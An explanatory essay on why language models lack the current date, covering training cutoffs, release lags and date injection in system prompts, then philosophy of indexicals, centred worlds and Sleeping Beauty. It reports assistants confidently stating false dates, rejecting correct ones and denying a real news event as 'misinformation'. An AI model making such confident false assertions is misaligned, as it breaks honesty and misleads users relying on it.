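# How a Language Model Agent Should Judge the Current Date and Its Location

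## Why a language model does not know today's date

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this from a very large collection of text, which includes nothing written after a certain date. People then use the program for months or years, usually without giving it a clock or any sign of where it is running. Engineering and the philosophy of belief both bear on how confident the program should be about the date and its location, and on how it should weigh the little evidence it gets.

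In *Cursor doesn't know the date*, a thread on the user forum of Cursor (a code editor with a built-in language model), a developer wanted to add "last updated" stamps to some documentation and asked the assistant for the day, date and time. The assistant answered "Today is Wednesday, February 14, 2024", then said it had no access to the current time. It did lack that access, so it had no basis for giving a date. The weekday matched the date, which made the answer look careful. The developer's post is undated, but a reply gives a sample time in March 2025, so the answer was probably about a year out of date. The thread does not name the model, but the date most likely came from the period its training text covered.

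### Training, release and service

Developers build a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model processes general text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. OpenAI says it pre-trained its gpt-oss models on trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). In post-training, developers use smaller, more selective sets of examples to teach the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that both stages influence which year a model treats as current.

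The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. For gpt-oss it is June 2024. Coverage of the last months before a cutoff is thin, because people keep writing about any given month for years afterwards. Anthropic publishes two dates for its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data. *Claude Fable 5.1* puts the "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable, five months earlier.

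After the training cutoff, the developer still has to finish training the model and test it. The time between the cutoff and the release to users is the release lag, which can differ even between models with the same cutoff. Claude Fable 5.1 has a cutoff of June 2026 and came out on September 1, 2026, a lag of about two months. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, came out in November. Anthropic lists the same cutoff for it, so its lag was more than four months.

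A model's service period runs from its release until the developer withdraws it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists September 1, 2027 as the earliest withdrawal date for Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data will by then be at least fourteen months old. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, more than two years after its training data ended in August 2023. OpenAI cannot end the service period of gpt-oss, because it let anyone download the weights.

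A language model does not know today's date mainly because its weights stay the same throughout its service period. If a developer trained a model to answer every question about the date with the day of its release, the answer would be correct for one day and wrong for the rest of the service period, and no other fixed answer would do better. Developers replace models with newer versions, but each new version also has fixed weights, so it still has to get today's date from outside them.

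### What a model receives in a run

A run is one use of a model on one conversation or task. Every run starts from the same trained weights, and nothing passes from one run to the next unless a person or program puts it into the input. Any sign that a run is happening in March rather than October must therefore be in the input. Part of the input is the system prompt, which is text that the operator (the company or developer offering the service) places before the conversation. User messages are what the person types or attaches. Tool output is text returned by a program the model has called, such as a clock or a web search. An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools repeatedly, with little supervision between steps, and much of what it reads is tool output.

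One participant in the Cursor thread wrote a standing rule that makes Cursor run the computer's `date` command and reuse the result for the rest of the session. Another set up a scheduled job that keeps updating an instructions file with the current time, so that the date is already there when a conversation starts. Others complained that these workarounds were over-engineered and asked why the company did not simply put the date in the system prompt.

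Chat products commonly supply the date in the prompt. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reproduces the English text that precedes conversations in Anthropic's own apps. Near the end, it gives the model's cutoff, June 2026, and instructs the model to answer as "a highly informed individual" from that month would when talking to someone from the current date. The published text has a placeholder for software to replace with the date. OpenAI's message format for gpt-oss has a similar slot. In OpenAI's sample code, this field is for the date the conversation starts, but a long task may end on a later date.

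The same model may not have this information when a developer reaches it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send text to another and get text back. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that updates to the prompts in its apps do not apply to the Claude API. If a developer sends only a question through the API, the model answers without the date it would have been given in the app.

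At least one model has given the date through an API, although a participant in the Cursor thread wrote that no AI would. The programmer Simon Willison sent the words "current date" to OpenAI's GPT-5 through its API and received the correct date, August 15, 2025. When he added a system prompt asking for French, the answer came back in French with the same date. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, concluded that OpenAI was inserting its own prompt before the developer's. OpenAI was still inserting the date in February 2026, when a developer complained in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* that it was spoiling tests that had to be frozen on an earlier day. Whether a model has the date therefore depends on the input to the particular run, and the model's name is a poor guide.

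### The cutoff, the date and the gap between them

People often confuse three questions: when the training data ends, what the date is now, and what has happened in between. The Cursor answer is an example, if the explanation above is right, because it gave a date from the training period as today's date.

A model's training data ends on a fixed date that its developer can publish once, but the model can still get that date wrong. In the forum post *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, the user dmarkin reported that GPT-5.4 cited its system prompt, gave its cutoff as June 2024, and declined to state later facts reliably. OpenAI's documentation gives the cutoff as August 31, 2025. If the documentation is correct, an error in the system prompt led the model to treat fourteen months of its training data as outside its knowledge.

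The current date changes daily, so a model needs a fresh source for it. Even a perfect source doesn't tell the model what has happened since its cutoff. Claude Opus 5 has a cutoff of May 2026. With the date October 30, 2026 in its system prompt, it can work out that it is missing five months of news, but not what the news was. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5 from that day includes a notice about some of this news. The company suspended access to two other models on June 12, 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on July 1. According to the prompt, Claude knows about these events "only from this notice".

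An answer to one of these questions constrains the others. The present is always later than the training cutoff. A truthful notice about July 1, 2026 shows that the current date is no earlier than that, though it may be much later. Knowing both the current date and the cutoff gives a rough idea of how many officeholders, prices and software versions will have changed.

### Credence and Bayes' rule

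Evidence about the date is usually incomplete, so it helps to have terms for partial confidence. A credence is a degree of confidence, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A prior is the credence a reasoner holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence by how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if the claim is false.

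Bayes' rule connects them, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the credence that it is true divided by the credence that it is false, so a credence of 0.8 makes odds of 4 to 1. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A guest dozes off after lunch in an unfamiliar house and wakes 99 percent sure that the time is between three and four. The clock on the wall shows twenty past nine. Before looking, the guest would have given a 1 in 20 chance that a clock like this had stopped, which is odds of 1 to 19. A stopped clock is equally likely to show any time on the dial, so the chance that it shows a time outside the hour from three to four is 11/12, or about 0.92. A working clock would show such a time only if the guest were wrong about the hour, which has a chance of 0.01. The likelihood ratio is 0.92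 divided by 0.01, or about 92. Multiplying 1/19 by 92 gives odds of nearly 5 to 1, so the guest should be about 83 percent confident that the clock has stopped.

Suppose instead that the guest has slept off a fever, has little idea how long that took, and is only 50 percent sure of the hour. The clock, its reading and the prior are unchanged. A running clock would give a reading outside that hour half the time, so the likelihood ratio falls to 0.92 divided by 0.5, or about 1.8. The odds that the clock has stopped are then roughly 1 to 10, a credence of about 0.09. The surprising reading was strong evidence against the clock only because the first guest had a good sense of the time. A model at the start of a run, with no information about how long ago its training ended, is much more like the second guest.

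A clock known to have stopped at 9:20 shows that time whether it is noon or four o'clock. Since the reading is equally probable at any time, the likelihood ratio between any two times is 1, and the reading leaves their odds unchanged.

### What goes wrong in practice

A model's lack of any memory of a recent event likewise doesn't show whether the event happened, because the weights would hold no record of it whether it took place after the training cutoff or never took place. Yet AI products have treated the missing record as proof that nothing happened. In January 2026, the magazine Wired asked several of them about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, by US forces some hours earlier. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, running a model with a cutoff of September 2024, replied "That didn't happen".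 The search service Perplexity presented outdated information as current, answering that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025", and attributed reports to the contrary to misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

Wired regarded this denial as expected behavior for systems with a training cutoff, but Columbia Journalism Review disagreed. Its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, two days after the raid, and got a correct answer because the product searched the web. The company is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so they blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. Their test shows that a model with an old cutoff can still answer correctly, but one repeated question is not enough to measure how often such decisions go wrong, and there was far more coverage to find by January 5. Even without a search, the cutoff did not justify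 a flat denial, because the model lacked the evidence to rule out the raid. It could reasonably have said that such an unusual event was unlikely, or that it could not tell whether it had happened.

Models reject correct dates as well as correct news. On June 24, 2025, a participant in the Cursor thread posted an answer in which the assistant placed that date in the future and attributed it to a software bug. Google's Gemini 3 similarly rejected 2025 as the current year. Another user, whose web application tracks when websites' security certificates expire, reported that Cursor repeatedly objected to correct dates or took the year to be 2024. In such work, the error leads directly to missed deadlines, because a certificate that expires this month, in July 2025, appears to have a year left if the model takes the month to be July 2024. A third user asked Cursor to look for errors in an application's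 logs and got back problems that were several days old.

Web searches can make a wrong assumption about the year harder to notice. An agent that assumes the year is 2024 may add "2024" to its query when it wants the latest version of a tax form or a software library. The search engine then returns pages from 2024, which look to the agent like confirmation. These pages are hardly evidence of the current year, because the same query would return much the same pages in 2024, 2025 or 2026.

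## Beliefs about now and here

Better search results alone would not have given that agent the date. Suppose it had an accurate chronicle that listed every event from 2000 to 2050 by date. It could look up who held office in March 2027 or which version of a software library was the latest in October 2031, but it still would not know which entry was today's. Since the 1960s, philosophers have studied what the agent would be missing, mostly through stories about people who are lost or have lost track of time.

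An indexical is a word such as "now", "here" or "I", whose reference depends on who uses it, when and where. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* explains that the meaning of such a word stays fixed while its reference varies. "Today" always means the day the speaker is speaking, so it refers to a different day every day. A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world is like. People normally need an indexical to express one.

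### The professor, the amnesiac and the two gods

Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979) describes a professor who wants to be on time for a department meeting and correctly believes that it begins at noon. At noon the professor is sitting motionless in the office, then suddenly gets up and goes. The belief that the meeting begins at noon cannot explain this, because the professor had held it all along. The professor's new belief that the meeting starts now explains it.

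Perry argues that replacing "now" with "noon" fails to explain why the professor gets up to go to the meeting. The belief that the meeting starts at noon leads the professor to get up only if the professor also believes that it is now noon, and this second belief contains the indexical "now". Perry therefore calls the indexical essential. He also rejects the explanation that the professor comes to believe a special kind of proposition, one that is true at some times and false at others. Perry imagines that the professor has written "My meeting starts now" on the board and has believed for hours that this sentence is true at noon. That belief also fails to explain why the professor gets up at noon.

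Similarly, an agent that renews security certificates may have the correct expiry date, December 15, 2026, but it will have no reason to hurry on December 14 unless it also has the information that today is December 14.

Perry's best-known case about place is Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but however much he reads, he does not know that he is Lingens or that he is standing in aisle five on floor six. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) asks how Lingens could find out. The books help him only when he combines them with his awareness of what he is seeing. If he can work out that exactly one person in the world has that view, and that this person is Lingens in aisle five, he knows who and where he is. Evidence about the date works in the same way. An agent can use a truthful report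 of a past event to set an earliest possible date for today only if it adds the premise that it is reading the report now.

Lingens might just need to read more, but Lewis describes two gods who inhabit the same world and know exactly which world it is, so they know every proposition that is true there. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If such gods are possible, what they lack cannot be knowledge of a proposition. The gods don't know who they are, but Ball notes in *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts* that such cases need not involve the first person, since beliefs about "now" are just as apt to change what someone does, as they did for Perry's professor.

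It is unclear how much a story about omniscient gods can establish, because cases of this kind have to be peculiar, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) points out. An ordinary person nearly always fits some description that nobody else fits, so a full enough record would locate that person.

Language models come closer to the gods' situation than people do. Suppose a thousand users send a model only the words "What year is it?" through an API, some in 2026 and some in 2027. Every run has the same weights and the same input. If the same complete log of all thousand runs were added to each input, the model could read the date of every run but still could not tell which run it was in. If one user had opened with an unusual sentence, the model in that run could tell, because only one entry in the log would match.

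### Centred worlds

Philosophers often represent what someone believes as a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way for things to be. Believing that a certain glue dissolves in acetone means taking the actual world to be one of those in which it does. The gods have narrowed the set down to a single world and are still ignorant of something, so Lewis divided the possibilities more finely. In the form now standard, a centred world is a triple

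⟨w, i, t⟩

in which w is a possible world, i is an individual in that world, and t is a time at which i exists there. Lewis found the idea in the work of W. V. Quine, who had paired a world with a point in space and time. Lewis suggested pairing it with an inhabitant instead, and dealt with time by treating the believer as a momentary stage of a person.

"It is December 2026" then has as its content the set

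{⟨w, i, t⟩ : t falls in December 2026 in w}

A world whose history runs through 2026 and beyond contributes only some of its triples to this set. But a dated claim, such as the claim that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, is true or false of a whole world, so each world contributes either all of its triples to the claim's set or none. Learning dated facts therefore only rules out whole worlds. The remaining worlds still contain November 2026 and January 2027 as well as December, so an agent can't work out the current date from these facts alone.

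A small example shows how the two kinds of uncertainty combine. A model gives a credence of 0.6 to the claim that version 5 of some software library comes out in November 2026. It also thinks its run is equally likely to be taking place in September or in December 2026. If the two questions are independent, its credences are:

| | Run in September 2026 | Run in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 5 comes out in November | 0.3 | 0.3 |
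| Version 5 does not come out | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The model's credence that it is December 2026 is 0.5, the total of the right-hand column. Its credence in the dated claim that version 5 comes out in November is 0.6, the total of the top row. A user who asks for the latest version wants to know whether version 5 is out now, which is true only in the top right cell, so the model's credence in that is 0.3. If the training data included a release schedule firm enough to make the model certain of the November release, this credence would rise to 0.5, and only information about the date could raise it further.

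Lewis saw that the usual theory of rational choice carries over almost unchanged. Probabilities and values attach to centred worlds instead of worlds, and "All else is just as before." Choices need this finer division. Lewis imagines that Lingens knows he is in one of two libraries, either Stanford's, where the way out is down, or Harvard's Widener, where it is up. He also knows that there is a lost amnesiac in each. Whether he should go down depends on which amnesiac he is, and knowing which world he is in doesn't tell him that, because both amnesiacs are in the same world.

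### Stalnaker's case for ordinary propositions

Robert Stalnaker, the best-known critic of Lewis's account, holds that what people believe and assert is always an ordinary proposition, true or false of a world as a whole. His best argument concerns communication and memory. At three in the afternoon an engineer tells a colleague, "The server is down now." The colleague believes it, and remembers the next day that the server was down then. According to Stalnaker, the engineer expressed a proposition that the colleague accepted and still believes the next day. On Lewis's account, the content of the engineer's belief was a set of centred worlds in which the server is down at the centre's time t. The next day the server is running again, so that content is false for both of them, and the colleague must have replaced it with a different one to still be right. It is simpler to suppose that people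 share and remember the same piece of information.

Stalnaker then has to explain how anyone can be ignorant of the time. Lewis describes an insomniac who knows that he lies awake all night on February 13, 1978, but at 3:49 a.m. does not know what time it is. Schwarz, in *Stalnaker on self-location II*, sets out the kind of answer that Stalnaker gives. The insomniac's wondering is a particular event, and he does not know whether he lives in a world where it happens at 3:49 or one where it happens at 2:10. So his ignorance of the time is ignorance about which world is actual. For a model, the corresponding proposition would be that this particular run takes place in December 2026. Stalnaker also has to say that Lewis's gods are impossible, because on his view a god who knew which world was actual would know which god he was.

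Schwarz's main objection is that Stalnaker's theory links each believer to a position in the world but never explains how that link produces the right action. For example, two people who want to meet may both know that one of them must turn left and the other right. They agree on every relevant proposition and want the same outcome, yet they turn in different directions. Weber's *Indexical Beliefs and Communication* disputes the supposed advantage itself and argues that Stalnaker's proposal fails.

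Other sceptics think "now" and "I" pose no special problem. They see another instance of Gottlob Frege's puzzle about how someone can believe that the evening star is a planet and doubt that the morning star is one, when both are Venus. Torre and Weber reply in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles* that objective information can resolve Frege's cases but not those about self-location. An astronomer can clear up the confusion about Venus, but Lewis's gods already know every objective fact and still don't know which god they are.

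Who is right makes little difference to estimating a date, because the arithmetic is the same whether a credence of 0.5 goes to a set of centred worlds or to the proposition that this run takes place in December. Lewis's version is more convenient because it does not require the agent to single out its own run from a thousand others with identical input. The choice matters more for how such beliefs should change over time, the subject of a long dispute about a case called Sleeping Beauty.

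### Rip Van Winkle

In Washington Irving's 1819 story, Rip Van Winkle falls asleep in the mountains and wakes twenty years later, thinking he has slept one night. He walks into his village and declares himself a loyal subject of the king, although the American Revolution took place while he slept.

Perry explains the mistake by separating the state a believer is in from what the believer believes by being in that state. All the professors who have ever been ready to say "The meeting is starting now" were in the same kind of state, but their beliefs concerned different times. To keep the same belief as time passes, people usually change their state, from "the meeting will begin" to "the meeting is beginning" and then to "the meeting has begun". Rip woke in the same state he had fallen asleep in, but the date had changed, so that state now amounted to a new set of beliefs, mostly false, such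 as that he was a young man.

David Kaplan, whose *Demonstratives* is the standard theory of indexicals, used the sleeper to ask a narrower question, whether Rip has lost his belief about the day he fell asleep. As Bozickovic reports it, someone who thinks "today is beautiful" can keep that belief the next day by thinking "yesterday was beautiful". Rip does this when he wakes, but his "yesterday" refers to a day about twenty years too late. The philosopher Gareth Evans thought that someone so wrong about how much time had passed had lost the belief. In a later essay, *Rip Van Winkle and Other Characters*, Perry sided with Kaplan and argued that beliefs are remarkably easy to retain. That seems right for most of what Rip remembers. He can still think of the day as the one on which he went up the mountain, and if he remembers fine weather, he remembers correctly.

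Rip still knows a great deal. Everything he knew with a date attached is still true, including the order of events before he slept and the time between them. His present-tense beliefs are less reliable, especially those about things that change quickly. He is still right about where the river is, because rivers move slowly. When he says "today", the word refers to the day on which he says it, even if he has another day in mind. If he looks up and says "It is sunny today", he may well be right. If he says "King George rules here today", he is wrong, although the same words would have been true on the day he is thinking of.

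A model in use long after its cutoff resembles Rip in most of these respects. Its knowledge of what was true at a particular date remains useful. Its present-tense knowledge goes out of date unevenly, so it will be right about the capital of France for much longer than about the latest version of a web browser. It also starts each run as training left it, with no adjustment for the time that has passed. Telling either of them the date helps only partly. Rip can then correct his age and suspect that the king is dead, but he still doesn't know about the Revolution.

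Unlike Rip Van Winkle, a language model has no last waking day to remember. It learned from text that millions of people wrote on many thousands of different days, and that text becomes sparse towards the cutoff. So even if a model assumes that no time has passed, it has no definite date to treat as today.

Assuming that no time has passed is a much worse mistake for a model than it was for Rip. Before he met anyone, one night was by far his best guess, because people do not sleep for twenty years. For a model in service, a gap of zero is close to impossible, because models are released some time after their training cutoff. The model may have read about such lags in its training data, and its system prompt may state its cutoff outright.

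Rip wakes with a long beard and a rusty gun, which could have made him suspicious before he reached the village, but a model's weights show no such signs of passing time. Rip also has to learn the truth only once, whereas a model may need the same correction in every run.

### The answering-machine puzzle

Rip misjudged the day he was speaking, but with recorded speech it can be unclear which day counts. Sidelle, in *The Answering Machine Paradox* (1991), starts from a rule that nearly everyone accepts: "I", "here" and "now" refer to the speaker, place and time of the utterance. Anyone who says "I am here now" therefore seems to say something true. Yet people used to record "I am not here now" on their answering machines, and callers correctly took the message as true. If "now" refers to the time of recording, the message is false, because the speaker was standing beside the machine. If "now"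 refers to the time of the call, the message is true, but it conflicts with Kaplan's theory, which requires the speaker to be at the place of utterance at the time "now" refers to.

Sidelle proposed that a recording lets someone make an utterance later, when the caller hears it. Stefano Predelli proposed that "now" and "here" refer to whatever time and place the speaker intends. The two proposals can give different results when a message is received later than expected. Suppose someone leaves home at eight in the morning and writes "I am at the gym now" in a note for a partner who is due back at five. The partner gets back at nine in the evening, after the writer has left the gym for a friend's house. The note is false if "now" refers to the time of reading, but true on Predelli's view, because "now" refers to five o'clock, as the writer intended.

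According to *Shifty Characters*, the rules for words like "now" change when people begin to use certain kinds of recording technology. Connolly keeps Kaplan's rule and explains a recorded phone message as a kind of make-believe, in which the person who recorded it is speaking at the other end of the line at the moment of the call. All these theories try to account for the fact that callers learn something about the time of their call. In practice, a reader has to work out which time a text is about, because the word "now" is not enough to settle it.

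In much of the text that models learn from, "now" refers to the time of writing, so in an article from 2019 it still means 2019 to someone reading in 2026. In other text it refers to the time of reading, as when a banner on a shop's website says "We are closed now". Training data mixes the two kinds, often without dates, so its uses of "now" refer to many different times, all of them either earlier than any run of the finished model or unconnected with it. A model can learn which name follows the words "the current prime minister is" from thousands of articles that were true when they were written. If it produces that sentence in December 2026, "current" refers to December 2026, and the sentence may be false even though the model has copied its sources faithfully.

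In conversation, a user reads the model's text seconds after the model writes it, so the theories rarely conflict. Problems arise when text is read much later. An agent may write in a documentation file that version 5.2 is now the latest, or leave a note for a later run that the tests are currently failing. A run that reads the note three weeks later should read it as describing the day it was written, but may read it as describing the present. Dating the note removes the ambiguity under all of these theories.

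*Indexicals and Utterance Production* (2010) distinguishes the person communicating, the production of the sentence, and the mechanism that person chose to convey it. The distinction applies to dates in system prompts, because an operator may write "The current date is" months in advance and have software fill in the day when each conversation starts. "Current" then refers to the start of the conversation, and the date is right. If the operator instead types in a fixed date and forgets about it, the date becomes wrong, like a "back on Monday" message left on an answering machine long after that Monday has passed.

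### If a model has no beliefs

Whether language models have beliefs in the full sense is an open question, and the philosophers' definitions allow either answer. Lewis defines beliefs as the states that play a certain role in causing behavior. A model that gives the year as 2024, uses "2024" in its searches and counts deadlines from 2024 has something that plays at least part of that role. Perry treats readiness to say the sentence that expresses a belief as one criterion for having it, but only for "articulate sincere adults", and it is hard to know what sincerity would be in a model.

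The argument about identical runs does not depend on whether the agent has beliefs, because it rests on a fact about the program. Two runs with the same weights, settings and input produce each possible reply with the same probability, whatever the month. An agent can also miss a certificate's expiry date without believing anything.

Centred worlds are also useful even if a model has no beliefs. They can represent the situations a run might be in, and anyone can score the probabilities a model states for different dates against the actual dates of its runs, as with weather forecasts.

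Some of the other questions depend on whether a model has beliefs. If it has none, it makes no sense to ask whether it has kept or lost one, as Kaplan and Evans asked about Rip. There would also be no act of wondering for Stalnaker's account to place in time. Predelli's account would have trouble too, because it relies on what the speaker intends. For a model's text, the intentions might have to come from the operator or the user, and perhaps neither has thought about what "now" would mean.

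## How beliefs about the time should change

At half past eleven, Perry's professor is certain, correctly, that it is not yet noon. Half an hour later the same belief is false, although the professor made no mistake and nothing unexpected happened. The standard theory of how evidence should change beliefs cannot handle this case. Philosophers have proposed several replacements, which disagree about some questions that bear on a model's estimate of the date.

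### Why the usual rule fails

The usual rule is conditionalization, and it covers someone who learns E and nothing else. The new credence in any claim A should equal the old credence in A on the supposition that E is true:

new credence in A = old credence in (A and E) ÷ old credence in E

Bayes' rule follows from this. *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs* (Titelbaum, 2008) gives the example of Marilynn, who knows that someone has thrown a fair die and then hears that the result was odd. Her credence was 1/6 in a three and 1/2 in an odd number, so her new credence in a three is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3.

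If the old credence in A was 1, then "A and E" was as probable as E, and the fraction is 1 whatever E is. A credence of 1 therefore stays at 1, and a credence of 0 likewise stays at 0. This does no harm with the die, because the number it showed never changes. But at half past eleven the professor's credence in "it is noon" was 0, so a professor who followed the rule could never come to believe that the meeting was starting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Richard Jeffrey's looser rule, which allows for uncertain evidence, fails just as badly.

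Avoiding absolute certainty does not help much. Suppose the professor gives "it is noon" a credence of 0.001 at half past eleven, and later looks up at a clock that shows noon. If the clock is 99 times more likely to show noon when it is noon than when it is not, the odds rise from 1:999 to 99:999, which is a credence of about 0.09. The professor would stay in the chair, 91 percent sure that the clock was wrong. The mistake is to treat a credence about half past eleven as a credence about the present. A model makes the same mistake if it counts what was true at the end of its training as evidence against a later date.

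### Moving credences forward

One repair lets credences move with the time. Schwarz, in *Changing minds in a changing world*, moves each possibility forward to the next point at which information arrives, and only then conditions on that information:

new credence in A = old credence that A will be true after the move, given that E will be true after the move

A baker whose wall clock has stopped is 70 percent confident that it is two o'clock and 30 percent confident that it is three, and sets a kitchen timer for an hour. When the timer rings, the baker should be 70 percent confident that it is three and 30 percent confident that it is four. The baker then hears schoolchildren in the street, which has a chance of 0.2 at three and 0.6 at four. Multiplying each confidence by the matching chance gives 0.14 for three and 0.18 for four, so the baker should now be about 56 percent confident that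 it is four. The same shift applies to certainty, so a baker who had been sure that it was two would now be sure that it was three.

The main argument for this shift rule is that it maximizes the accuracy an agent can expect its later credences to have. Schwarz (2025) shows this in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, provided that each possibility has exactly one continuation. According to Schwarz's *Dynamic rationality*, Christopher Meacham arrived at the same rule, but hardly anyone else has accepted it. Most philosophers think that rational belief depends only on present evidence, so past beliefs matter only if they are part of that evidence. Schwarz replies that if "evidence" means present sensory input, people would have to suspend most of their beliefs about their surroundings whenever they closed their eyes.

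The shift rule has a more practical weakness for estimating dates, because it does not supply credences about how far to move each possibility. The baker had a timer, but an agent that does not know whether an hour or a year has passed must already have those credences before it can apply the rule.

### Reasoning through claims that do not change

Titelbaum's repair does not move anything. In one of his cases, Olga wakes and her clock is blinking "6 a.m." It reset during the night, but she is sure it is at most a few hours off. She goes back to sleep, and when she wakes again it is blinking "2 p.m." On her first waking, her credence in "the clock now reads 2 p.m." was 0, so conditionalizing on it would require dividing by zero.

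Titelbaum has Olga replace every claim about "now" with a claim whose truth does not change. On the second waking, she is certain that the present is the second time she wakes. Her credence that it is now afternoon should therefore equal the conditional credence she had, on first waking, that it would be afternoon the second time, given that the clock would then read 2 p.m. If that was 0.9, she should now be 90 percent confident.

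This method works only if the agent has a description that it is certain fits only the present moment. Schwarz notes on his blog that people have one whenever they are certain that nobody else ever has exactly their current experiences. They can then replace "It is raining" with the unchanging claim that it rains whenever and wherever anybody has those experiences. A model has such a description only when no other run receives the same input. When there is none, Titelbaum adds a detail to the story that supplies one. The result then depends on the judgment that the detail does not change the answer.

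### Conditioning world by world

In another approach, the agent ignores what it believed about the time a moment ago. It starts from credences about possible worlds and drops every world in which nobody ever has the agent's present evidence. It then scales up the credences of the remaining worlds so that they add up to 1, and divides each world's credence among the positions in that world at which someone has the evidence. Joseph Halpern and Mark Tuttle built a rule of this kind for computer systems in 1993, and Meacham later defended essentially the same rule for people.

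Suppose a sedated hospital patient forgets each fire drill before the next. The patient gives a credence of 0.4 to a single drill at two in the morning, 0.4 to drills at both two and four, and 0.2 to no drill. When the alarm sounds, the patient should rule out the last possibility and raise the other two to 0.5 each. The patient should then divide the 0.5 for two drills equally between two o'clock and four o'clock, and so be 75 percent confident that it is two o'clock.

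The patient can apply the rule without knowing how long ago the last waking was, which makes it attractive for a model at the start of a run. When the evidence can occur at most once in any world, there is nothing to divide, and for such evidence Schwarz calls a version of this rule the most popular answer in philosophy. The rule runs into difficulties when the evidence can occur more than once, because it depends only on whether the evidence occurs in a world, not on how often.

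For example, a model might think it equally likely that 90 percent or 10 percent of its users write in French. If a run's whole input is the word "Bonjour", the model should become more confident in the higher figure. But with millions of runs, some run is practically certain to receive that input in either case, so the world-by-world rule leaves each hypothesis at a probability of one half.

### The prisoner without a clock

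In 2003 Frank Arntzenius described a prisoner who can foresee a change in credence but has no reason to make it early. The prisoner is in a cell without a clock. At six in the evening, the prisoner learns that a fair coin toss determines whether the light will go off at midnight or stay on all night. At that point the prisoner's credence that the light will stay on is 0.5.

At half past eleven the light is on whichever way the coin fell. By then, though, the prisoner has partly lost track of the time. Suppose that, going by an inner sense of time alone, the prisoner is 60 percent confident that midnight has not yet come and 40 percent confident that it has. Before the prisoner considers the light, the possibilities are:

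| | Before midnight | After midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Light stays on all night | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Light goes off at midnight | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Because the light is on, the prisoner can rule out the bottom right cell of the table. The remaining cells add up to 0.8, and the light stays on in cells totaling 0.5, so the prisoner's credence that it stays on is 0.5 divided by 0.8, or about 0.63. At six, the prisoner can predict this figure, as can anyone else who knows how the prisoner's sense of time behaves.

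The prisoner therefore violates Reflection, the principle that a person's present credence should equal the credence they expect to have later. Arntzenius concluded that rational people can violate it. This seems right, because the prisoner would have to know when midnight was to keep the credence at 0.5 until then. Even if the prisoner knows in advance that the credence will drift, they can't correct for it without a clock to show how far it has drifted.

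The prisoner has lost track of the time but remembers everything else. In *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, Halpern argues that the whole family of puzzles likewise arises because agents do not know what time it is, rather than because of imperfect memory, which economists had blamed. He points out that computers are often in this position, because many systems have no shared clock. In *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness*, Spohn accordingly gives separate rules for changes in belief that come from an inner sense of time and for those that come from forgetting.

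### Sleeping Beauty

In the best-known case of this kind, a person loses track of time and doesn't know how many times she will be woken. On Sunday, experimenters tell Beauty that they will put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they will wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When Beauty wakes, she cannot tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

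Adam Elga, who brought the puzzle to philosophers' attention in 2000, argued for one third. If Beauty learned that it was Monday, she should be equally confident of heads and tails, because the experimenters could just as well toss the coin on Monday night. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she should be equally confident of Monday and Tuesday. The three possibilities (heads on Monday, tails on Monday and tails on Tuesday) are therefore equally likely, so the probability of heads is one third. This answer also fits the frequencies, because about a third of all wakings would follow heads if the experimenters repeated the experiment many times.

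David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is one half. Beauty's credence in heads was one half on Sunday, and only new and relevant evidence should change it. She already knew that she would wake up. On waking, she learns only that today is Monday or Tuesday, and Lewis held that this is not evidence about how the coin landed.

Lewis gives a credence of 1/2 to heads on Monday and 1/4 to each of the tails wakings. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads should rise to 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3. This is awkward because the experimenters may not have tossed the coin yet, so Beauty would be 2/3 confident that a fair coin is about to land heads. Lewis accepted this and held that learning the day gives Beauty special evidence about how the toss comes out. Double halfers keep her credence in heads at 1/2 before and after she learns the day. The shift rule gives a different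 result if Beauty follows it without allowing for the erased memory. On Sunday she is certain that her next waking will be on Monday, so when she wakes she will be certain that it is Monday. Schwarz calls this steadfast halfing.

| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Heads, once she learns it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elga | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
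| Double halfers | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Steadfast halfers | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

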